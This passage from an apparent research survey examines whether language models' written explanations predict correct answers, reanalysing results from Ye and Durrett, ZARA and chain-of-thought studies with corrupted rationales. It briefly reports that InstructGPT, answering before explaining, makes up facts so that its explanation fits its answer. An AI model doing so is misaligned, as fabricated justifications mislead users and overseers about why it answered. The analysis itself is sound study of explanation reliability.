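| Model and dataset | Order | a | b | c | d | Right if factual | Right if nonfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, ADVHOTPOT | explanation first | 152 | 47 | 3 | 48 | 76% | 6% |
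| | answer first | 126 | 47 | 9 | 68 | 73% | 12% |
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | explanation first | 122* | 60* | 24* | 44* | 67% | 35% |
| | answer first | 120 | 9 | 17 | 104 | 93% | 14% |
| OPT-175B, SYNTH | explanation first | 66 | 127 | 9 | 48 | 34% | 16% |
| | answer first | 91 | 69 | 8 | 82 | 57% | 9% |
| GPT-3, SYNTH | explanation first | 91 | 57 | 26 | 76 | 61% | 25% |
| | answer first | 104 | 27 | 27 | 92 | 79% | 23% |
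| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | explanation first | 211 | 18 | 4 | 17 | 92% | 19% |
| | answer first | 201* | 7* | 3* | 39* | 97% | 7% |

All these counts are calculated from the published percentages. Those marked with an asterisk are approximate, because the published agreement rates, 66.5% and 95.8%, don't give whole numbers out of 250. The table uses the nearest counts that fit the other figures.

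In every row, answers with factual explanations were right more often than answers with nonfactual ones. But when OPT-175B wrote a factual explanation before its answer, the answer was still wrong about two-thirds of the time. The agreement rate in that row, 45.6%, is well above the model's 30.0% accuracy but below the 70% that would come from marking every explanation nonfactual, since 70% of the answers were wrong.

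### Why consistency tells a reader little

Only three of the 250 E-SNLI explanations were inconsistent, so consistency could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones there. (The published figures imply that one and a half of those three accompanied right answers, so at least one figure must be slightly off.)

ADVHOTPOT has more inconsistent explanations to compare. With the explanation first, the same algebra gives 228 consistent explanations, 152 of them (67%) with right answers, and 22 inconsistent ones, 3 of them (14%) with right answers. An inconsistent explanation was thus a strong sign that the answer was wrong, but few explanations were inconsistent. Answers with consistent explanations were right only slightly more often than answers overall, 67% compared with 62%.

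For InstructGPT on SYNTH with the explanation first, consistency had a slightly higher agreement rate than factuality (68.8% versus 66.5%), probably because of how SYNTH explanations begin. In the passage about Mary, both Kevin and Danielle are students, and the question is who hangs out with a student. The model might start its explanation with "Kevin is a student" and continue with "and Christopher agrees with Kevin". Both statements are true, but they would lead the model to the wrong answer, "Christopher". The consistency check would catch this error because the question is about hanging out, not agreeing.

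When Ye and Durrett swapped the two statements ("Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student") but kept the explanation before the answer, InstructGPT's agreement rate for factuality rose to 97.2%. However, only 53.6% of its explanations were factual, compared with 72.8% before, and its mean accuracy over several draws of examples was about 8 points lower. In this order, the explanation begins with the name that will be the answer, so the model in effect answers first and then justifies its answer. A small change to the explanations in a prompt can therefore make the model's own explanations a better guide to its answers while making the answers less accurate.

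### When a bad explanation tells more than a good one

On ADVHOTPOT with the explanation first, 62% of all answers were right, but only 6% were right when the explanation was nonfactual, a drop of 56 points. When the explanation was factual, accuracy was only 14 points above the overall rate. The shifts differ partly because overall accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each grade is, so the rate for the rarer grade has to lie further from the average. Factual explanations were almost four times as common as nonfactual ones, and the shift for nonfactual ones was almost four times as large. On SYNTH with the answer first, the two grades were about equally common, and the shifts were 38 points up for factual explanations and 41 points down for nonfactual ones.

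If a model usually explains itself well, a good explanation can't add much evidence that its answer is right. When text-davinci-002 explained before answering, 86% of its answers were right overall, compared with 92% of those with factual explanations and 19% of those with nonfactual ones.

Lucky right answers are also much more common on tasks with only a few possible answers. If the answer could be almost any name, place or number, a model that relies on a false statement is unlikely to reach the right one by luck. Wei and colleagues gave this as the likely reason so few of LaMDA's right answers on GSM8K had faulty reasoning, and they expected such cases to be more common on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

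Other hand checks fit this expectation. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues read text-davinci-002's reasoning for 50 right and 50 wrong answers to five-choice commonsense questions. The reasoning was incorrect for 22% of the right answers. In these cases the model typically listed several choices instead of one, and the scoring took the first. For example, when asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model concluded "B, C, and D" and got credit for B, exercise.

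*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) examined 55 of ChatGPT's explanations on questions about whether one text follows from another. In about 14.5% of cases the answer was right and the reasoning was clear, in 9.1% the answer was right but the reasoning was too vague to judge, and in 23.6% the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong.

| Model and task | Possible answers | Right answers with faulty explanations |
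|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, GSM8K | any number | 1 or 2 of 50 |
| InstructGPT, ADVHOTPOT, explanation first | open-ended | 3 of 155 |
| InstructGPT, SYNTH, explanation first | four names | about 24 of 146 |
| text-davinci-002, commonsense questions | five choices | 11 of 50 |
| ChatGPT, inference questions | a few labels | 13 of 26 |

The trend is only suggestive because the studies tested different models and used different definitions of a faulty explanation. The last row uses the three groups of correct answers just described.

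### How far to trust the result

The samples are small, but the gap on ADVHOTPOT is too large to be explained by chance in which questions Ye and Durrett used. When the explanation comes first, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a correct answer is about 70% to 82% after a factual explanation and 2% to 16% after a nonfactual one. These intervals don't account for variation between prompts. Ye and Durrett graded explanations from only one sampled set of solved examples per setting, and the SYNTH results with reordered explanations suggest that another prompt could change the strength of the link considerably.

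The authors graded the ADVHOTPOT explanations themselves and could see the answers. Someone who knows an answer is wrong may look harder for a mistake in its explanation. High agreement between the graders doesn't rule out this bias, because they may share it. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) reports that correctness, plausibility and completeness strongly drive people's choices between explanations, so an overall impression of quality can mix several judgements. Grading factuality separately should reduce that risk, because the grader only checks whether the passage supports each statement.

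Even a strong bias wouldn't explain the whole ADVHOTPOT result. If half of the 48 nonfactual grades given to explanations for wrong answers should have been "factual", answers would be right 68% of the time after a factual explanation and only 11% after a nonfactual one.

A more serious limitation on SYNTH is that the grading rules create much of the link between factual explanations and correct answers, because a consistent explanation for a wrong answer must contain a false statement. When InstructGPT answered before explaining, it gave 104 wrong answers with consistent explanations, and the rebuilt table contains exactly 104 wrong answers with nonfactual explanations, so the rules alone can account for that number. The experiment did show that InstructGPT nearly always writes an explanation that fits the answer it has already given, making up facts if necessary.

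By Ye and Durrett's published percentages, only about 57% of GPT-3's wrong answers had nonfactual explanations when the explanation came first (76 of 133). For InstructGPT, the figure was about 42% (44 of 104). The GPT-3 figure doesn't support their claim, in a caption to some SYNTH examples, that GPT-3 "almost always" gives a nonfactual explanation with a wrong answer, whichever comes first.

The OPT-175B figures also conflict with each other. When the model gave its answer before its explanation, 160 of the 250 explanations were factual and 203 were consistent, so at least 113 must have been both. By the published rules, all 113 should accompany right answers, but OPT-175B gave only 99 right answers. Either a figure is wrong or the grading program didn't follow those rules. Three other SYNTH rows have similar but much less important conflicts, of one to three examples each.

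In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (2023), the link between correct reasoning and correct answers is even more clearly built in, because the researchers counted reasoning as correct if it contained the words of the correct answer. On 50 commonsense questions, answers were right in 16 of the 23 cases with correct reasoning and 3 of the 27 with incorrect reasoning. This large gap is unsurprising, since a model that mentions an answer in its reasoning will often go on to choose it.

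On ADVHOTPOT, by contrast, some wrong answers had explanations that were both factual and consistent. When the model wrote its explanation before its answer, 47 of the 95 wrong answers had factual explanations and 76 had consistent ones, so at least 28 had explanations that were both. Ye and Durrett don't describe these cases. Perhaps some explanations were true and seemed to support the answer but didn't fully address the question. The published totals imply that between 76% and 84% of the answers whose explanations passed both checks were right.

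The percentages also depend on the difficulty of the test set, which Ye and Durrett deliberately built so that about half the answers would be right. On easier questions, both kinds of explanation would come with right answers more often. Suppose a model got 90% of questions right, but its right and wrong answers each came with factual explanations as often as InstructGPT's did on ADVHOTPOT. About 95% of its answers with factual explanations would then be right, compared with about 26% of those with nonfactual ones. Discarding every answer with a nonfactual explanation would therefore lose one right answer for about every three wrong ones removed.

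## 2022 and 2023: using explanation quality to decide which answers to trust

A person who has to check every explanation against the passage saves little time by using a model, so Ye and Durrett looked for a program to do the checking. Because their own factuality grades had matched answer correctness on 80% of the ADVHOTPOT questions, even a rough automatic check might identify many wrong answers.

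### Rejecting answers on SYNTH

SYNTH is the easy case, because a factual explanation there consists of two sentences copied from the passage. Ye and Durrett used the format in which InstructGPT answers before it explains. They took the model's five most probable answers, the most that OpenAI's interface would return, each with its own explanation. A program went down the list, rejected any answer whose explanation contained a sentence that wasn't in the passage, and stopped at the first one that passed. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%, or from 131 right answers out of 250 to 187. (InstructGPT scored 54.8% in the graded sample, so the solved examples in the prompt were probably different.)

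One passage in the paper includes these facts: Eric answers Kevin, who is a pilot; Sarah answers Amy, who is an engineer; and Anthony believes Justin, who is a pilot. The question is who answers a pilot. The model chose "Sarah, because Amy is a pilot and Sarah answers Amy." The program would reject Sarah because the passage contains "Sarah answers Amy" but not "Amy is a pilot". If the next candidate were Eric, "because Kevin is a pilot and Eric answers Kevin", the program would correctly accept him, since both sentences are in the passage.

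The program could still accept a wrong answer, because it compares the explanation with the passage but not with the question. If the next candidate were Anthony, with the explanation "because Justin is a pilot and Anthony believes Justin", the program would accept him too. InstructGPT rarely writes an explanation like this when it answers first, because its explanations then nearly always fit both the question and the answer.

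This result is less useful than it looks, because anyone who can write a program to find those two sentences in the passage could add a few lines to find the answer without a language model. Still, the experiment shows that InstructGPT often had the right answer further down its list, and that its explanations could be used to reject many of the wrong answers above it. For comparison, two smaller language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, scored 50% or lower after fine-tuning on 16 examples.

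### A score for freer explanations

Explanations in the other two datasets don't copy whole sentences, so exact matching won't work. Ye and Durrett gave each explanation a score between 0 and 1 instead, and trained a calibrator, a small model that uses the score to adjust InstructGPT's probabilities:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the list of InstructGPT's probabilities for the possible labels, v is the explanation's score, and [p; v] is p with v added at the end. The calibrator multiplies this list by a grid of weights, W, and adds b, a constant for each label. The softmax function then turns the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. With three labels, the calibrator has only 15 numbers to learn (12 weights and 3 constants). Learning them takes some extra labeled examples, but nobody has to write explanations for them. The natural comparison is an older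 kind of calibrator, softmax(Wp + b), which uses only the probabilities.

On ADVHOTPOT, the score measures how many of the explanation's words appear in the passage:

- score of a sentence = the share of its words that appear in the paragraph that matches it best
- score of an explanation = the lowest score among its sentences

They used the lowest because a single false sentence makes the whole explanation nonfactual.

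In an explanation about the founder of the Australian Associated Press, the sentence "Australian Associated Press was established by Keith Murdoch in 1935" scores 10/10 because all ten of its words appear in one paragraph. The next sentence, "Keith Murdoch was born in 1885", scores 4/6 because the paragraph about Murdoch gives his dates in brackets, without "born" or "in". The explanation as a whole therefore scores 0.67, even though it is entirely true.

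In the manga example, InstructGPT wrote that Yōko Shōji's most famous manga is "Seito Shokun!" and, wrongly, that "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters. Six of the eight words in the first sentence match the paragraph about the artist. In the second, every word except "has" and "64" matches, which gives 3/5. This false explanation scores 0.60, almost as high as the true one about Murdoch.

A false explanation can also score higher than a true one. On another question, about the nationality of the photographer who made the artwork for the song "Crestfallen", InstructGPT correctly named Yelena Yemchuk but wrote that she "is Croatian photographer". The passage describes her as Ukrainian.

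| Explanation | First sentence | Second sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murdoch's birth year (true) | 10/10 | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| Chapters in the manga (false) | 6/8 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| Photographer's nationality (false) | 6/7 | 4/5 | 0.80 |

(These counts leave out punctuation, possessive endings, and the words "First" and "Second". A different way of splitting the text into words would change them slightly.)

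A false explanation often differs from the passage in only one word, and a harmless rewording lowers the word-overlap score just as much. Correcting the number of chapters in the manga explanation would have raised its score only from 0.60 to 0.75. Ye and Durrett describe word overlap as a weak signal and suggest that a model trained to recognise entailment should be able to do better.

For E-SNLI, the score is the share of the explanation's words that appear in the first sentence of the pair, which has even less to do with truth. In the bowling example, the sound explanation "Not every person is a girl" shares two of its six words with the sentence about the bowler and scores 0.33. For a sentence about two construction workers having a conversation in a truck, the model wrote the false explanation "two people are outside a truck", which scores higher, at 0.50.

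### What the calibrators gained

On E-SNLI, a calibrator can change the model's answer, so the measure is accuracy. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each total number of labelled examples, including the 32 in the prompt. Before calibration, InstructGPT scored 56.8% without explanations and 59.4% when it explained after answering.

| Method | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 40.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 | 54.9 |
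| No explanations, calibrated on probabilities | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Answer first, calibrated on probabilities | 64.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Answer first, calibrated on probabilities and overlap | 64.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

With 32 labels, the overlap score gave no advantage. With 128, it added 3.1 points, or about eight more correct answers out of 250. Of the full 11.7-point gain over ordinary few-shot prompting, 6.0 points came from adjusting the probabilities and 2.6 from putting explanations in the prompt. Text-davinci-002 scored 69.1% on the same dataset with no explanations and no calibrator, so moving to the next model helped as much as all these steps combined.

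The 3.1 points also probably don't come from explanation quality. In the formula, v raises or lowers each label's score by an amount that doesn't depend on which label InstructGPT preferred. The calibrator therefore can't learn to trust the model's choice when the explanation is good and distrust it when the explanation is bad. It can learn that low overlap tends to go with a particular label. For instance, explanations for "neither" may often mention things that the first sentence leaves out. Ye and Durrett don't test this.

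ADVHOTPOT has no fixed set of labels, so the calibrator adjusts only the system's confidence in each answer, not the answer itself. It combines the answer's probability with the overlap score, and here a low overlap score can lower confidence in whatever the model answered. This is useful if a system may decline to answer when its confidence is low.

The measure for this task is the area under the coverage-accuracy curve. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, starting with those it is most confident about. The area is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets three right. If the wrong answer is third in order of confidence, the accuracies for the top one, two, three and four answers are 100%, 100%, 67% and 75%, which average 85%. If the wrong answer comes first, they are 0%, 50%, 67% and 75%, which average 48%. A random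 order would give 75% on average, the same as the model's accuracy on all four questions.

| Method | Labelled examples | Area |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 6 | 59.6 |
| Explanation first | 6 | 64.4 |
| Explanation first, calibrated with overlap | 32 | 66.0 |
| Explanation first, calibrated with overlap | 64 | 68.8 |
| Answer first | 6 | 58.4 |
| Answer first, calibrated with overlap | 64 | 62.6 |

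The best result is 9.2 points above the prompt without explanations (Ye and Durrett write 7 points in their text, which doesn't match their own figures). About half of this gain comes from getting more answers right, since explaining first raised mean accuracy by 5 points and the area by 4.8. The other 4.4 points come from ranking the answers better.

InstructGPT's mean accuracy in this format was 58.2%, so a random ranking would give an area of about 58 and a perfect one about 90. Ranking by probability alone gets about a fifth of the way from random to perfect, and adding the overlap score gets about a third of the way. Ranking by human grades would do somewhat better. In the graded sample, where accuracy was 62.0%, putting all the answers with factual explanations first would give an area of about 75. That is 13 points above the accuracy, compared with 10.6 for the calibrator, and this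 ranking doesn't use the model's probabilities.

### ZARA: selecting answers by plausibility

Chen and colleagues wanted to use plausible explanations to train a better model. They first checked whether plausibility goes with correctness, using a model with 2.7 billion parameters, UnifiedQA-3B, on four tasks:

- ComVE: decide which of two sentences makes less sense.
- SBIC: decide whether a social media post is offensive.
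- E-SNLI: label a pair of sentences, as before.
- ECQA: answer a commonsense question with five choices.

For each task, they fine-tuned the model on 48 solved examples rather than using few-shot prompting. They repeated this with 60 different sets of examples and randomly sampled 350 of the resulting answers with their explanations. Three graduate students then judged whether each explanation justified the model's answer. On all four tasks, answers with plausible explanations were much more likely to be right than answers with implausible ones.

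The raters often disagreed. On 100 examples that they all graded, their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.60 on ComVE to 0.36 on E-SNLI. They could also see the questions, and on some tasks this makes it hard to find a wrong answer plausible. In one ComVE pair, someone drives either a car or a computer to the gas station. An explanation for the wrong choice would have to persuade the raters that driving a car there makes no sense. Wrong answers are easier to defend reasonably on ECQA, as the couch example shows.

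Chen and colleagues used textual entailment models to estimate plausibility without human raters. They wrote a template for each task that converts an answer and its explanation into a pair of sentences. For ComVE, the explanation "you can't drive a computer" should contradict the sentence that the model picked as nonsense, "i drove my computer to the gas station". For ECQA, the explanation should entail a sentence of the form "The answer of the question … is state park". Three off-the-shelf entailment models scored each pair, and their average score for the expected relation was the plausibility estimate. These estimates generally rose with the human ratings, most clearly on ComVE and SBIC.

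The rest of the method, called ZARA, is self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. The fine-tuned model answered and explained 350 unlabelled questions. ZARA kept the answers whose estimated plausibility was above a threshold (0.9 on three tasks and 0.8 on SBIC), added them to the 48 original examples, and trained a new copy of the model on the larger set.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining, for three sizes of model:

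| Task | 200 million parameters | 770 million | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 67.3 → 74.1 | 81.3 → 87.2 | 89.0 → 93.7 |
| SBIC | 67.5 → 72.9 | 71.1 → 74.7 | 71.7 → 76.1 |
| E-SNLI | 75.0 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 86.0 | 87.4 → 89.5 |
| ECQA | 41.4 → 39.5 | 57.2 → 57.6 | 65.9 → 70.0 |

Accuracy rose in every case except for the smallest model on ECQA. Chen and colleagues suspect that retraining made the smaller models forget some of their commonsense knowledge. The two smaller models also had little to learn from on ECQA, where only about 13 new examples per run passed the threshold, compared with roughly 100 or more on the other tasks.

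The selected answers were right more often than randomly chosen ones on every task, and the answers with the lowest plausibility scores were right least often. But it isn't clear how much of this is due to the explanations. The E-SNLI template includes both original sentences along with the explanation, so the entailment models could confirm the predicted label by solving the problem themselves and ignoring the explanation. Running the templates without the explanations would settle this, and so would selecting answers by the model's own confidence, but the reported comparisons include neither. They also don't include retraining on randomly selected answers, so part of the gain may come from having more examples.

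The retrained models' explanations also scored higher on BERTScore, which measures similarity to human-written explanations. But on each task this score is almost a fixed multiple of accuracy (about 0.91 on ComVE) both before and after retraining, as it would be if explanations for wrong answers scored zero. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the explanations themselves improved.

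### What an explanation adds to the question and the model's confidence

Good explanations and right answers can go together just because both are more common on easy questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions, 90% of its answers are right and 90% of its explanations are plausible, and on the hard ones both figures are 30%. Suppose also that within each group, plausible explanations are no more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Over all 200 questions, 90 of the 120 plausible explanations come with right answers (75%), compared with 30 of the 80 implausible ones (37.5%). This gap would help a reader who can't tell which questions are hard, but a reader who can would learn nothing more from the explanations about which answers are right.

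*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model's correctness can be predicted from the question alone, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. Checking an explanation is worthwhile for deciding which answers to trust only if it improves on such a prediction.

The most direct test is an "observability ladder" by Algaba and colleagues (2026), in which a reader is given different amounts of information and predicts whether an answer is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports that how much the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, helped the reader varied substantially with whether the reader could see the prompt and how capable the reader was, so there is no single figure for what an explanation adds. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that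 predictions across different questions may rely on how difficult the questions are.

Surface features of the language in a model's reasoning seem to predict correct answers only weakly on some tasks. *CoRA* (2026) tests these features using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On medical and elementary science questions, many of the values were between 0.50 and 0.60. Values were higher on mathematics, where Qwen2.5 reached 0.741 after training designed to align its confidence with its reasoning, compared with 0.592 after a standard training method. The human factuality grades on ADVHOTPOT have an AUROC of about 0.74, calculated from the rebuilt table. The datasets differ too much for a close comparison, but checking what an explanation claims seems more promising than counting features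 of its wording.

The model's confidence while it reasons can also help identify right answers, without anyone having to read the explanation. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tracks this confidence through solutions to mathematics and general knowledge questions. Confidence in short stretches near the end generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence in earlier stretches did. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tests whether a steady fall in uncertainty from step to step predicts a right answer. On 300 solutions it did, even after controlling for the number of steps and the final uncertainty, but the AUROC with all three factors was only 0.627.

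In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) propose a confidence score based on how the written reasoning converges on an answer. They offer it as an alternative to sampling many answers and measuring how often they agree, which takes a lot of compute. The score could be useful when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, but reasoning can converge just as steadily on a wrong answer.

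The 2022 gain on SYNTH would hold up against a comparison that includes the question and the model's confidence. The procedure chooses among answers to the same question, so difficulty can't explain the gain. It also improves on the model's confidence, since without the check the system would return the most probable answer. The result is weaker than it looks, though, because the checking program nearly solves the task by itself.

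Ye and Durrett ran something close to the right comparison on ADVHOTPOT. They tried a calibrator by Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) that replaces the overlap score with a numerical representation of the text, computed by RoBERTa. With 64 labelled examples, it reached an area of 66.1, compared with 68.8 for the overlap score. With 32, the areas were 65.6 and 66.0. The larger gap is 2.7 points, but each result varied by about 3 points between training sets. RoBERTa's representation is also long, which makes it hard to learn from with 64 examples, so a stronger predictor based on the question might close the gap.

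The overlap score's advantage on ADVHOTPOT might therefore disappear, and the E-SNLI gain is doubtful for the reasons above. The human factuality grades would probably keep more of their predictive value, because a false statement about a birth year is evidence against that answer however hard the question is. But a reader today could give the passage and question to a much stronger model and compare its answer with the original, and the explanation might add little to that comparison.

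## Late 2022 to 2025: prompts whose explanations are wrong

The filters and calibrators of 2022 and 2023 worked on explanations written by a model, but people also write explanations into prompts. If these help by showing the model how to solve a problem, wrong ones should lower its accuracy. Several groups tested this by damaging the explanations. Some found that accuracy fell only a little and others that it collapsed, mostly because they had damaged different aspects of the explanations.

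### Useless steps and right answers

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) took eight solved arithmetic examples by Wei and colleagues and rewrote each explanation by hand so that its steps no longer led to the answer. They kept only the opening facts, which repeat the question. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many remain.

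| | Valid explanation | Invalid explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening facts | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42. | The same |
| Next step | In total they had 32 + 42 = 74. | Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. |
| Last step | After eating 35, they had 74 − 35 = 39. | Since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39. |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

The difference between the sisters is beside the point, and the 6 comes from nowhere. But every equation is true, and the same goes for all eight rewritten examples. Seven of the eight also end with the right answer. (The exception gives 37 golf balls instead of 33.)

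The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved. The text-davinci-002 results are from 800 test problems. Text-davinci-003 was OpenAI's next version of that model. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on many tasks, including arithmetic with worked reasoning.

| Model | Answers only | Valid explanations | Invalid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 |
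| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

Results were similar on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, such as who someone's grandchild is. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, text-davinci-002 scored 20.6 with examples that gave only answers, 45.2 with valid explanations and 39.4 with invalid ones. Two of the four examples rewritten with invalid explanations end with a wrong answer.

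Valid explanations raised text-davinci-002's score by 33.1 points, to 48.5, and invalid ones raised it by 24.1, to 39.5, so invalid explanations kept 73% of the gain. Wang and colleagues say that invalid explanations keep over 80–90% of the performance. Their figure is higher because it compares total scores (39.5 is 81% of 48.5), which include problems the model can solve without explanations.

The loss of nine points is also too large to be chance. The model solved 196 of the 800 problems with only one of the two prompts, 134 with the valid explanations and 62 with the invalid ones. The paper's claim that a systematic difference is unlikely is therefore too strong, at least for this model.

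Still, text-davinci-002 didn't imitate the bad reasoning. When its final answer was right, its explanation nearly always reached it by sound steps. It made the same kinds of mistakes under both prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned to solve such problems in training, and that the examples mainly show what the output should look like. Flan-PaLM's results fit this well, since it was trained the most on such problems and its performance didn't drop.

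### Relevance and order

Wang and colleagues divided each explanation into two components to find out what the examples do contribute. The *bridging objects* are the numbers and equations or, for factual questions, the names. The *language templates* are the words around them. A component is relevant if it concerns the things in the question, and coherent if no step relies on a later one.

They then returned to the valid explanations and removed one quality at a time. To make the numbers irrelevant, they gave Leah 19 chocolates instead of 32 and recalculated everything that followed. To make the wording irrelevant, they swapped in text about Patricia, who wants to donate her hair. To make the explanations incoherent, they shuffled the numbers or the phrases.

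| Explanations in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 47.2 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| Numbers and wording out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 |
| Numbers and wording irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| No explanations | 15.4 | 15.2 |

When the explanations in the prompt used irrelevant numbers and wording, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no explanations. The researchers read 20 of the model's own explanations, and 15 were off topic too, often about cats and dogs or passengers and buses. When the wording in the prompt was out of order, 14 of 20 were also disordered. So the model copies the subject and order of its examples more readily than it copies a bad plan for solving the problem.

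These tests don't separate the qualities as cleanly as their names suggest. Shuffling the steps makes an explanation invalid as well as disordered. With its numbers shuffled, the chocolate example has 42 pieces remaining and then gives 39 as the answer. Replacing the numbers also changes the final answer (to 21, for Leah), so it is no longer the correct answer to the example's question.

### Harder tasks

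Critics objected that these results came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which the best models had scored below the average human rater when they answered directly. They tested Codex with three solved examples per task and, for most tasks, about 200 to 250 questions. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy was highest with valid explanations, slightly lower with invalid ones, and lowest with examples that gave only the answers. The order varied from task to task, and because only one model was tested, it's hard to know how general the result is.

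Schaeffer and colleagues' invalid explanations always end with the right answer, and at least some keep useful material. One example asks for the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )". The invalid explanation removes two of the "not"s on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives, and correctly arrives at False. The reason is nonsense, but the procedure works because removing two negations never changes the value of such an expression. The explanation also keeps a correct reminder about which operations to evaluate first. Schaeffer and colleagues describe their prompts as containing "completely illogical reasoning", which is too strong for this example.

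While preparing the prompts, they found errors in three that other researchers had published as valid. One gives 123 as the product of −61 and −3, but the first number should have been −41. Another gives a wrong position after a series of steps. The third only misspells a name. The original authors confirmed all three errors, and nobody seems to have noticed any effect on the scores.

### False sums and missing results

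*Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022), by Ye, Iyer, Durrett and colleagues, seems to contradict all this. The researchers split an explanation into a *computation trace*, which is the chain of intermediate results, and the wording that connects them. They damaged each part on three tasks: joining the last letters of two words, tracking a coin through two possible flips, and GSM8K.

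The table gives accuracy in per cent for InstructGPT on the letters task and text-davinci-002 on GSM8K.

| Explanations in the prompt | Letters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 26.5 |
| Complete | 85.0 | 57.5 |
| First intermediate results left blank | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| False intermediate results | 67.5 | 16.5 |
| Results without the wording | 46.5 | 45.5 |

Every kind of damage to the explanations lowered accuracy in these tests. On GSM8K, replacing the first result with a blank removed nearly all of the gain from explanations, possibly because a model that copies the blank has no intermediate result to build on. False results led to lower accuracy than no explanations. Bare equations such as "32+42=74, 74-35=39" kept about three-fifths of the gain, so the wording contributes something, but the calculation contributes more.

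False explanations affected text-davinci-002 much less on the easy tasks. When every example contained false letters, it still joined the correct letters 99.5% of the time, compared with 100% with complete explanations and 16.0% with none. InstructGPT was less robust, and its accuracy on coin flips fell from 100% with complete explanations to 52.0% with false ones, below the 68.0% it scored with none.

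### Where the findings conflict

The same model, text-davinci-002, kept most of its gain on GSM8K with one set of wrong explanations but scored below its baseline with another. In the first set, the explanation of Leah's problem has a plan that can't solve it, but the arithmetic and the final answer are correct. In the second, the plan is correct (add, then subtract), but the explanation has 32 + 42 = 62, so subtracting 35 gives a wrong answer of 27.

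| Explanations | Plan | Sums | Final answer | Accuracy | Change from no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, invalid steps | wrong | true | mostly right | 39.5 | +24.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, irrelevant numbers | right | true | wrong | 27.5 | +12.1 |
| Ye and colleagues, first result blank | right | incomplete | right | 29.5 | +3.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, false results | right | false | wrong | 16.5 | −10.0 |

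This comparison suggests that the false sums caused much of the harm. With irrelevant numbers, every example also had a wrong final answer, yet accuracy stayed well above that of the prompt without explanations. This reading is tentative because the two groups used different prompts and got different scores even with undamaged examples. A proper test would vary the sums and the final answers separately within one prompt.

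The two studies' results seem to conflict on one point. Ye and colleagues also tried explanations taken from other examples, which have nothing to do with the question, and text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K rose from 26.5% to 34.5%. With the thoroughly irrelevant explanations described earlier, it fell from 15.4% to 11.0%. The explanations were constructed somewhat differently, but none of the differences obviously accounts for the opposite results.

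Later work suggests that wrong steps matter more when the task is unfamiliar. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted inaccurate steps between the correct ones and left the final answer unchanged. One of their tasks is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. An inserted step might be "5 + 9 = 14", which plays no part in the solution and contains a 9, a digit that base 9 doesn't have.

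With clean explanations, GPT-3.5 got 46.4% of the base-9 problems right. It got 23.2% right when two of the ten steps were inaccurate, and only 6.0% when six of fourteen were. Correct but irrelevant steps, such as a remark about the number of oceans on Earth, lowered accuracy less, and it was still 26.6% with the largest number of them. The effect varied between tasks. On average, inaccurate steps lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 32.8% on questions about family relationships, and from 32.7% to 26.0% on translating commands into sequences of actions.

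GPT-3.5's training data presumably contained far more ordinary arithmetic than base-9 arithmetic, so the model probably relied more on the prompt to learn the procedure. This would fit the finding that damaged examples did not affect Flan-PaLM, which had the most relevant training. But the type of damage also differs. The inserted steps steer the model towards base-10 arithmetic, the mistake it is likely to make anyway.

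### Labelling the wrong explanations

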